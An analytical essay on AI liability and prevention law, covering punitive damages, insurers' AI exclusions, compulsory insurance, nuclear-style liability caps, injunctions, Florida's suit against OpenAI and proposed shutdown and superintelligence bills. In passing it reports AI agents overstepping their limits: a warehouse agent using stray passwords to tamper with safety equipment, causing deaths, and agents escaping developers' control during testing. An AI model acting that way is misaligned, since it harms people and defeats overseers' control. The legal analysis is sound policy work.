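Courts normally allow punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. In California, where the malfunction case takes place, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. The developer published its figure of 6 in 400 and recommended human approval, so the families would have little chance of getting punitive damages. Weil wants courts or legislatures to drop the requirement of such misconduct in the kind of AI cases he describes, because the awards he proposes are meant to make companies pay for risk, not to condemn them.

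State courts and legislatures can do that, but only within constitutional limits. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In the clinical trial, they are 200 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Weil's best precedent is from 1993, when the Court upheld an award 526 times the plaintiff's actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more. The awards he proposes would go further, because they depend mostly on the danger to people other than the plaintiff.

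The jury would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, and that a jury knows more than a regulator did because it has seen how the system failed. He adds in the AXRP interview that juries need not be accurate, as long as their errors are not consistently too high or too low. That is a fair answer if the errors are small, but here they could be huge. The $8 billion and $8 trillion awards differ only because one jury believed an expert who put the risk at one in a billion and the other believed an expert who put it at one in a million, and hardly anyone could tell which expert was right.

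Companies might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. After the warehouse deaths, the developer could train its agents never to touch a gas detector. That would prevent similar lawsuits, but the agents would still use stray passwords. Weil concedes the problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would make the award larger when preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. In the warehouse case, a jury might find that training the agent to respect limits on its access would have prevented the deaths and reduced many other dangers, which supports a high award. The rule is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate how much the training would have reduced the large risk, and nobody knows how to measure that either.

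### What insurers will cover

An insurer can pay when a company cannot, and it can charge more for a company that takes greater risks. In 2025 and 2026, however, many insurers were trying to take on less AI risk.

AI Central's *The coverage gap*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked for permission to exclude AI claims from standard business policies. Berkley's wording would remove cover for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms most American commercial insurers use, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. Two of them remove cover for bodily injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

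Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the forms' definition of generative AI, which covers any model trained on data with the "ability to create content or responses", including computer code. The model behind the warehouse agent in the malfunction case almost certainly fits. If the deployer's insurer had added one of the two forms at the last renewal, the families might not get even the $5 million.

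*Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that by July 2026 state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. But insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and the Verisk executive who helped write the exclusion forms told Insurance Journal that month that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Customers may also resist. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called AI exclusions a "backward step" in a letter to insurers and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times.

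For now, most cover for AI is accidental. The same article cites an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk falls under ordinary policies that do not mention AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that an accident involving an autonomous vehicle, for example, often fits within a company's general liability or product liability policy. Some insurers that specialise in cyberattacks now explicitly cover AI, but they may pay much less for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of $5 million of cyber cover that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim. Such policies also tend to be written for break-ins, so they may not pay when a company's own agent does the damage with a valid password, as the warehouse agent did.

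The insurance available to AI companies is small compared with the damage a catastrophe could cause. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits instead. American regulators value a life at $13 million. At that rate, $300 million would cover about 23 deaths. George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurer called Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no such cover exists.

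Anthropic's filing for its share sale warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares the market with early insurance against hacking. At first, ordinary policies unintentionally covered hacking. Insurers then excluded it and eventually sold separate policies for it. AI insurance may develop the same way, but most hacking claims were small enough for insurers to pay.

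Insurers worry most that one fault could cause thousands of claims at once. A company that insures ten thousand houses in different towns can predict fairly well how many will burn down in a year, but if they all had the same faulty boiler, they might burn on the same night. Many businesses now rely on the same few AI models. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but a fault in a widely used model could lead to claims from all of the model's customers at the same time.

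### Making companies buy cover

Even if the cover existed, a judgment-proof company would not buy enough of it. The company worth $50 billion has a reason to insure only its own $50 billion, because premiums on the other $950 billion would fund compensation for strangers whom it would otherwise never have to pay. So several proposals would make insurance compulsory.

In theory, compulsory insurance solves this problem completely. If the law required $1 trillion of cover, a fair premium for a 1-in-1,000 risk of a loss that large would be $1 billion, which equals society's expected loss. A company that halved the risk would save $500 million in premiums. Because it would pay the premium when it released the model, it would have a reason to reduce the risk before any accident happened.

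Weil would require companies to carry more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A company could not release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money to do so. He still held this view in February 2026, when a notice for his talk listed insurance requirements alongside strict liability and punitive damages (Harvard College, 2026). Van der Merwe and colleagues also see some value in compulsory cover and mention a proposal to apply it to developers who publish their models' files.

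Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, far below the limit of up to $1 trillion that his paper had assumed. He suggested that the law start from the lower figure and let a company prove that it could get more. If the law required $1 trillion of cover now, nobody could release a frontier model. That would be a ban, which some people would welcome, but a legislature that wants one should probably pass it openly. If the law required only $10 billion, society would still bear $940 billion of a $1 trillion loss after the insurance and the company's own $50 billion had run out.

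Insurance would not combine easily with punitive damages either. California does not let insurers pay punitive damages, on the theory that the wrongdoer should bear the punishment. A legislature that adopted both of Weil's ideas would have to change that rule, or only the company's own assets could pay the punitive damages.

It is also uncertain how much insurers would do to make AI safer. They already use simulations to test some of the systems they cover. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that the risk of an unprecedented disaster is very hard to price, and that some scholars think people overstate how much insurers influence their customers' behaviour.

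### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when electricity companies wanted to build nuclear power plants and private insurers would offer only about $60 million of cover. It passed the Price-Anderson Act, which combines compulsory insurance with a limit on liability. After several amendments, the scheme now has two layers.

Under the US Price-Anderson Act, the operator of each large nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With more than 90 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. If the damage is greater, the Act commits Congress to consider what else is needed to compensate the public. That may mean taxpayers' money, but the Act does not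 guarantee any particular sum.

The scheme is good for victims of a moderately large accident. After a serious accident, operators give up many of their usual defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Compensation also does not depend on one company's finances. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, well within the first layer. No American accident has required money from the second layer or reached the cap.

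A cap on liability weakens the incentive to be careful. If the company worth $50 billion could never owe more than $16 billion, its expected loss from the 1-in-1,000 risk would fall from $50 million to $16 million. Weil rejects Price-Anderson for AI mainly for this reason. He adds that regulators can make up for the weaker incentive at nuclear plants because they know how to make a plant safe, but that nobody can write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe. He was replying to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had cited the Act only as an example of how a legislature can change tort law.

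Even without a cap on liability, a company may be unable to pay for all the damage. Japan put no limit on the liability of TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant. After the 2011 disaster TEPCO could not pay, and the Japanese government had to supply the funds and take control of the company. American victims of an AI disaster would probably also turn to the government, regardless of the liability rules, and some people in the AI and insurance industries have already called for a public backstop.

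An AI version of the shared layer would give each developer a reason to watch how carefully its competitors worked, because it would have to help pay for their disasters. However, there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If six of them each promised $50 billion, the total would be $300 billion, but a disaster that frightened the public away from AI might ruin all six at once.

A government could keep a public backstop without a cap by charging each developer a yearly fee for the risk taxpayers bear. Weil doubts that anyone could calculate this fee, because it is hard to measure how much a particular decision at an AI company adds to the danger. That worry is reasonable, but a jury would need a very similar number to set the punitive damages he proposes.

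### Whether liability deters

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make AI's creators liable for what they build. He urged Congress not to exempt them, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Liability cannot guarantee safety from a disaster that costs more than the creator owns, but his opposition to exemptions is easy to defend, because an exemption would remove even the $50 million incentive.

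Anthropic took a similar position in 2024, when it asked California lawmakers to amend SB 1047 so that companies would be responsible for "actual catastrophes" and would face less enforcement beforehand. Weil pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a statement about the risk of human extinction. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, so a company that worries about this risk and wants to rely on liability should support damages for near misses, or another measure that applies before an extinction.

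Van der Merwe and colleagues would give tort law only a secondary role, filling the gap until Congress passes proper safety regulation and supporting that regulation afterwards. Besides the limit on what companies can pay, they worry about the winner's curse. Suppose ten companies could each release the same dangerous model, whose expected harm is $1 billion, and each would earn $600 million from it. Nine estimate the harm correctly and hold back because their expected liability exceeds their earnings. The tenth wrongly estimates the harm at $100 million, so liability doesn't deter it from releasing the model.

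Weil answers that compulsory insurance would add a more cautious judge of the risk. This would help, because an insurer does not share the founders' enthusiasm and would lose its own money if the model caused damage. But if several insurers competed, the company would buy from whichever one thought the model safest, so the risk could still be underestimated. A regulator that sets a minimum standard for every company avoids this problem, though it may set the wrong standard.

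The three authors also fear that strict liability would prevent useful work, because AI companies create benefits that nobody pays them for. Weil proposes subsidies to reward these benefits, but Ramakrishnan has since disputed that reply. Weil also thinks regulators would hold back innovation more than liability would, by sometimes requiring expensive precautions that achieve little. A company that pays for its own accidents can choose the cheapest precaution that works. It also has a reason to look for new precautions, whereas under negligence it only has to adopt established ones. This seems right for accidents the company can afford. Once the damage exceeds what it can pay, its incentive to take precautions stops growing, and a fixed rule may do more, even if it is clumsy.

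In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law argues that it is too early to rely on liability at all. He says people do not yet agree on how AI companies should behave, and judges without technical training could make decisions that shape the industry for the worse. He also fears that 50 states would write 50 sets of rules, and that only large companies could hire the lawyers to deal with them.

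*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the first point. If people disagree about how dangerous AI is, a legislature will struggle to agree on safety rules. Strict liability does not require that agreement, because a company whose products turn out to be harmless pays nothing. Judges also need less technical knowledge, since they do not have to decide which precautions were reasonable. This argument is persuasive for ordinary accidents but not for Weil's punitive damages, because the court would have to quantify the risk that people disagree about.

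Weil also claims that strict liability avoids the problem of 50 sets of rules, because a company has nothing to comply with and just pays for the harm it does. This is too optimistic, because states could still disagree about which AI activities are abnormally dangerous, who pays when several companies are involved, and how large punitive damages may be. But these differences affect what a company owes after an accident, so they would not force it to design a separate product for each state.

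Lyons (2025) shares the concern about small companies, arguing in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that special rules for AI would favour rich companies over start-ups. But a start-up that cannot pay for the harm it causes passes the cost on to its victims. The deployer in the malfunction case could sell its agent cheaply partly because it was never going to pay for sixty deaths. Weil's insurance requirement would spare small companies whose systems are not very dangerous, though it would probably stop some from entering the market.

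Frazier and Weil also disagree about a Rhode Island bill, S 358, that Weil helped design. Frazier objects that it could make developers liable even if they were careful. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent secretly steals strangers' identities, and nobody can name a precaution the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the victims could recover from the developer if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill takes the fictive approach, and a court would presume that the agent had the state of mind that the court would infer in a human who did the same thing.

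The bill would help less in the malfunction case. The deployer had read the developer's warning about stray passwords, so it could probably have foreseen the agent's conduct. The bill's stricter rule would then not apply to the developer, and the families would have to prove negligence or a defect to collect from anyone with more than $5 million. Since the bill is meant to ensure that someone is liable, it should perhaps also require the liable party to be able to pay.

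### Makers of general tools

Another objection is that the maker of a general tool should not be liable for what its users do. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compares an AI model with an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he argues, they would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes him and calls for a federal law that separates users' liability from researchers' liability, with protections like those internet companies have.

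Weil replies that AI developers have more control over misuse than gun makers do. Since 2005, Congress has protected gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns, and Weil accepts that nobody can make a gun that works for defending a home but not for murder. AI developers can separate good uses from bad ones to some extent. They already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and liability would give them a reason to do it better.

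This reply is fairly strong in the misuse case. A manufacturer cannot make a motor that recognises a bomb, but the developer's model had already refused to help this user once, and a filter had flagged him. The objection is stronger when a model gives a true and ordinary answer that a criminal later uses, because strict liability could then lead to the excessive refusals that worry Ramakrishnan.

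Ng's comparison does not help the developer in the malfunction case, because nobody in that case used the tool to do harm. The warehouse manager wanted a lower electricity bill. If a blender's motor started by itself and cut off someone's finger, the motor's maker could be liable for a defective part. Motor makers have stayed in business under that rule for decades.

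## Whether a court or government can stop a dangerous system before anyone is hurt

The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a company from risking a disaster after which nobody could sue. The punitive damages Weil proposes would help only if a smaller accident happened first.

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe argue that building a system that could cause one must already be illegal. They compare it to firing a rifle towards a playground, which is a crime even if every bullet misses. American law has ways to stop dangerous conduct before it hurts anyone, but courts mostly use them against kinds of danger that have hurt people before. For example, a judge will readily close a footbridge built with bad steel because such bridges have collapsed. Before closing an AI project, the judge would have to decide whether it is more like the bridge, a dangerous animal or ordinary software, and that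 choice would largely decide the case.

### Injunctions

An injunction is a court order to do something or not to do it. If your neighbour is about to cut down a tree that will fall on your house, you can ask a judge to stop him, and the judge can fine or jail him if he ignores the order.

A full trial can take years, so judges also issue temporary orders. A federal judge normally asks whether the plaintiff is likely to win in the end, whether she is likely to suffer harm in the meantime that money cannot repair, which side the decision would hurt more, and what is best for the public. State courts use similar tests. In a typical example from 2025, two men complained that someone was using their likenesses to promote an investment fund, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found in its *Order* that they were likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable injury.

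A temporary restraining order is faster still, and can take effect before the other side can respond. In a case described in an order published by the Vermont Judiciary, a man sought one to block software updates that he believed would destroy four AI entities. The court explained that he would need specific facts clearly showing "immediate and irreparable injury".

In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, proposed a formula for weighing the harms. A court should grant a temporary injunction if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff without the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant with it. Suppose a state has a 10 percent chance of winning, and a halt until trial would cost the developer $2 billion. The right-hand side is then $1.8 billion, so the judge should order the halt only if the expected harm without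 it is more than $18 billion. If human extinction is again valued at $80 quadrillion, the judge should grant the order if the chance of extinction before the trial is one in a million, but refuse if it is one in a billion.

Few judges would decide a case this way. In a 2008 case about whales and the Navy's sonar, the Supreme Court ruled that irreparable harm must be likely, not merely possible. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster does not meet that standard, however many people would die.

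A private plaintiff in federal court must also show that the danger poses a concrete threat to her. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, fearing it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010. It held that speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone the right to sue, and that the defendant, the US government, did not control the collider.

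People who sue AI companies are in a somewhat better position, because several leaders of these companies say their own technology might cause a catastrophe, whereas the collider's physicists said the collider was safe. Many of the AI companies are also American. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* mentions a suit in which nonprofit groups accuse companies including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity. The companies will probably reply that the groups' fear is speculative too.

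### Public nuisance

A state attorney general can avoid much of this difficulty by suing over a public nuisance, because he acts for the whole community and doesn't have to show that he would be hurt himself. A private person can usually sue only if she suffers a different kind of injury from the rest of the public. Either plaintiff must prove that the defendant is unreasonably interfering with a public right, such as the right to health or safety. If nobody has been hurt yet, courts generally want proof that serious harm is highly probable.

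A case from Wilsonville, Illinois, is probably the most useful precedent for people who want a court to prevent a catastrophe. A company had buried toxic waste above an old coal mine. The waste had not injured anyone, but experts testified that the ground would sink and that the chemicals could leak or explode. In 1981 the state's highest court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste. One judge added that the worse the possible harm, the less probable it needs to be before a court steps in.

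If other courts adopted his view, a small chance of an enormous AI disaster might be enough for them to stop a system. But he was writing only for himself. The experts in Wilsonville could also explain step by step how the ground would sink, while experts on AI disagree about whether a model could kill everyone and, if so, how.

Florida has a much less helpful precedent. Miami-Dade County sued gun makers over shootings and asked the courts to make them redesign their guns. A state appeals court refused in 2001, holding that judges may not use injunctions to regulate an industry when the legislature has chosen not to regulate it. Trial judges across Florida normally have to follow that decision unless another Florida appeals court has disagreed. An AI company could cite the decision against almost any request for a judge to supervise how the company develops models.

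### Reckless endangerment

Reckless endangerment is a crime, so only a prosecutor can bring a charge. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits it by recklessly doing something that may put someone else in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. Suppose the technicians in the malfunction case had walked into the machine room, smelled ammonia and run out unharmed. A prosecutor could not charge manslaughter, but in some states could consider charging the deployer's managers with endangerment.

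States differ on how real the danger must be. Pennsylvania courts have held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone is not reckless endangerment, because the gun could not have hurt anyone. If the technicians had overslept and arrived after the leak stopped, the deployer could make the same argument. In a case about extinction, the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the AI system was capable of causing it, which experts dispute. It would be easier to prove that the executives knew of the risk, since many have discussed it publicly, but they would say that the benefits of AI justified taking the risk.

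The criminal penalties for endangering people are also too light to stop a dangerous system. California has no general offence of reckless endangerment. Florida makes it a crime to expose someone to injury through culpable negligence, but if nobody is injured, the maximum jail term is 60 days. A prosecution also does not stop the dangerous conduct before trial.

### Florida's request to halt new models

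On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a civil suit in Highlands County against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. He is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI. Florida's *Complaint* contains ten claims. Four are under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the others include negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance. Florida is seeking damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and permanent orders against misleading the public and collecting young children's data without their parents' consent.

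OpenAI tried to move Florida's suit to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back in September, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). She ruled that she had no jurisdiction and that "complete preemption" did not apply, meaning that federal law had not turned Florida's claims into federal ones. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides some of those claims.

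On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists his requests. The most ambitious would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval". He also wants to bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, calling it safe and accurate, giving it human attributes it lacks, or prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

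The motion relies heavily on statements by people at OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reports that the motion quotes Paul Christiano, a new board member, who sees "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, and Altman, who told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request and told the court that the defendants "themselves have publicly endorsed" such an order.

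OpenAI did not accept the invitation. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed out that it had already paused training of its most capable models three days earlier and said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards. He also said that policy should cover the whole industry, not a single company. The judge had not ruled when *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reported on the request, and apparently still had not by early December.

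Florida argues that its consumer law requires only a "clear legal right" to the injunction, which it can establish by showing that it will probably win the case. If the judge agrees, Florida won't have to prove that a disaster is close. It could instead show, for example, that OpenAI probably misled parents by advertising that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default".

That finding would support an order to withdraw the advertisement, and perhaps to keep minors off ChatGPT. It would hardly support a halt to all new models, because an injunction is supposed to fit the wrong it corrects. In June, Uthmeier did not ask for a halt. But his list of unfair practices includes designing a product "without adequate safety testing", and he can argue that independent approval would correct that. He would then have to show that OpenAI's testing of future models is likely to be inadequate. The July attack,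 which began in OpenAI's own tests, is good evidence for him.

The quotations are less useful to him than they seem, because Altman has called for rules that bind everyone, and a company can consistently want such rules without wanting to be the only one bound by them. Altman's public warnings also make it harder to claim that OpenAI hid the danger.

OpenAI's argument that it has already paused is fairly weak. Courts are wary of defendants who stop voluntarily, because those defendants can start again once the case ends. The pause also covers only the most capable models, while the injunction would cover every new one. OpenAI can object more convincingly that the request is vague. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, and Uthmeier's proposed wording does not specify who must approve a model or what the model must do to pass.

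### One state and a national company

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and nothing suggests it trains its models in Florida. A court with power over a defendant can sometimes order it to act outside the state, as when a divorce judge orders a husband to sign over a house in another state. But the consumer-law provision that Florida cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that the order would have any force outside Florida.

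The US Constitution also limits how far one state can control business in the others. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, although nearly all of the farms were in other states. California was regulating what shops could sell to Californians. Florida would have a better chance if it asked for something similar, such as a ban on offering Floridians new models without an independent check. OpenAI would then have to accept the check or leave a state where, according to the *Complaint*, ChatGPT has millions of users.

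This more modest order would protect Floridians from a dangerous chatbot, but it would not stop an agent from escaping during testing in another state, because OpenAI could keep training and testing models without selling them in Florida.

Uthmeier has made the more modest kind of request against Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook. He wants Meta to give young users in Florida protections that it introduced in New Mexico after a case there, according to WLRN's *Florida taking next step against Instagram after rejecting nationwide settlement* (2026). The judge can see that the company is able to comply, and the order would not have to affect anyone outside Florida.

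Different states could also give a company conflicting orders. California's attorney general wants a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, and that judge might choose different safeguards from the judge in Florida. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for one national standard, "not 50 discordant state ones" (Hindustan Times, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*), but Congress has not set one.

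### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress could give a federal agency the power to act nationwide. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would have to report incidents to the government. The response to an incident would escalate in stages from a slowdown to a full shutdown.

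The government now has no clear power to stop a dangerous system before anyone is hurt. Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law to keep some of Anthropic's models from the public for a time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that the AI industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

The power to stop a dangerous system helps only if someone knows about the danger in time. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents in July, but it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. An official in Washington would have known even less, so the duty to report incidents may matter more than the power to stop a system. In the malfunction case, nobody knew what the agent had done until the technicians died, and the Act would not have saved them. But if officials had heard about the deaths that morning, they could have made the developer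 restrict the same agent at other cold-storage warehouses by the afternoon.

A shutdown power could also be abused. A president might threaten to switch off a chatbot because he disliked its answers about him. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring written reasons and giving the company a hearing before a judge within days. To be useful in an emergency, the order would have to stay in force until the hearing, so a company could still lose several days of business to an unjustified order. A sudden shutdown might also hurt people if a hospital relied on the model, which is a good reason to act in stages when there is time.

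Apparently, neither chamber of Congress had passed the bill by early December. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development. It would also create an agency, which Sanders's office says would have cabinet rank. The agency would monitor frontier models for dangerous abilities, supervise the removal of those abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

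The bill's status is less clear than the Kill Switch Act's. Sanders's office called it "forthcoming" on September 3, but MeriTalk reported that he had introduced it that day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that the sponsors had not released the full text and that their level of support was unclear. Congress had apparently not passed it by early December.

A summary quoted by MeriTalk defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This may be too broad. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could count as artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. If he is right, the ban might cover a product already on sale. Courts strike down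 criminal laws that are too vague to give fair warning, and a sentence of up to 20 years makes the problem more serious. The sponsors could replace the definition with a list of measurable abilities, but companies might then build models that fall just short of it.

The "corporate death penalty", which would close a company for good, would frighten investors more than SB 53's $1 million penalty does. But a closed company's creditors normally sell its valuable assets, and a dangerous model might be the most valuable one, so the agency would have to take control of the model before closing the company. Prison would also deter executives whose company could never pay for a catastrophe, because a sentence does not depend on how much money anyone has.

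Axios reports that some critics think talk of an AI apocalypse is hype for the industry and that lawmakers should concentrate on the harm AI is doing now. The sponsors can reply that AI agents have already escaped their developers' control, and that an agency able to inspect models could look for ordinary dangers too. A pause would still delay useful products along with dangerous ones, and Congress can be slow to set up an agency.

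Sanders's office compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is reasonable for training a frontier model, which requires enormous numbers of specialised chips that inspectors could look for. It is much weaker after training, because a model is far easier to copy than a bomb.

### Published models and foreign developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. An injunction binds the defendant and people acting together with the defendant, but not a stranger who already has a copy. In 2000 a federal judge in New York ordered a hackers' magazine to stop publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. Other people around the world kept copying the program, and some printed its code on T-shirts.

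The same problem would affect the Kill Switch Act, because a developer cannot shut down a model running on somebody else's computer. If the duty to keep a working switch applied to published models, the Act would in effect ban companies from publishing them. A ban would do considerable harm to small firms and university researchers, who rely on models they can download and study. If the Act exempted published models, a company could avoid the duty by publishing. A regulator could instead test each model before publication and let developers publish the harmless ones.

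If the man in the misuse case had run a published model on his own laptop, no filter would have flagged his messages and no company could have closed his account. The police could still have arrested him for murder, but once he had downloaded the file, no court order to a developer could have prevented the killing.

Developers abroad pose a similar problem. An American judge can order a foreign company to stop training a model, but a company with no staff or property in the United States can ignore the order. The government could keep the company's products out of American app stores and stop it from buying advanced chips. Sanders and Casar would use export controls and seek international agreements. Export controls can slow the training of new models but do nothing about existing ones.

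A pause in the United States would reduce the danger of an American AI agent breaking into an American hospital, whatever foreign companies did. It may also make other governments more willing to sign an agreement. Opponents often say that a pause would only let less careful foreign companies take the lead, which is a serious worry if the main danger comes from whichever system is most powerful.

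### What a judge can find out

Even a judge with power over the company has to decide how dangerous its system is, and most of the evidence is on the company's computers. A hearing on a temporary injunction may take place before the plaintiff has seen any of it. This is partly why Uthmeier's motion relies heavily on public statements and incidents OpenAI had disclosed. Christiano's opinion is worth taking seriously, but a judge can't check how he reached it or turn "a meaningful risk" into a probability.

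Courts have dealt with uncertain dangers before. In 1974 a federal judge shut down a Minnesota iron-ore plant that employed more than 3,000 people because it was releasing fibres similar to asbestos into the air and into Lake Superior, the source of Duluth's drinking water. An appeals court let the plant reopen two days later. The next year, with help from independent experts appointed by the courts, it found that nobody could prove the fibres would make anyone ill but that there was good reason for concern. It let the plant stay open and gave the company a reasonable time to clean up.

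A judge in an AI case could appoint experts too, and could order the company to show them its test results in private. The judge would need to find experts who understood frontier models and did not work for the defendant or its competitors. A compromise like the one in Minnesota would suit a danger that builds up slowly, but it would be a poor response to a system that might escape next week.

Evidence about one specific failure is much easier to judge. In the malfunction case, a judge who saw the developer's figure of 6 in 400 before the deaths could have understood it without deciding how likely extinction is. The judge could then have ordered the deployer to restore human approval for changes to safety equipment. The figure was public, but the two technicians had never heard of the agent, and nobody had asked a court to act.
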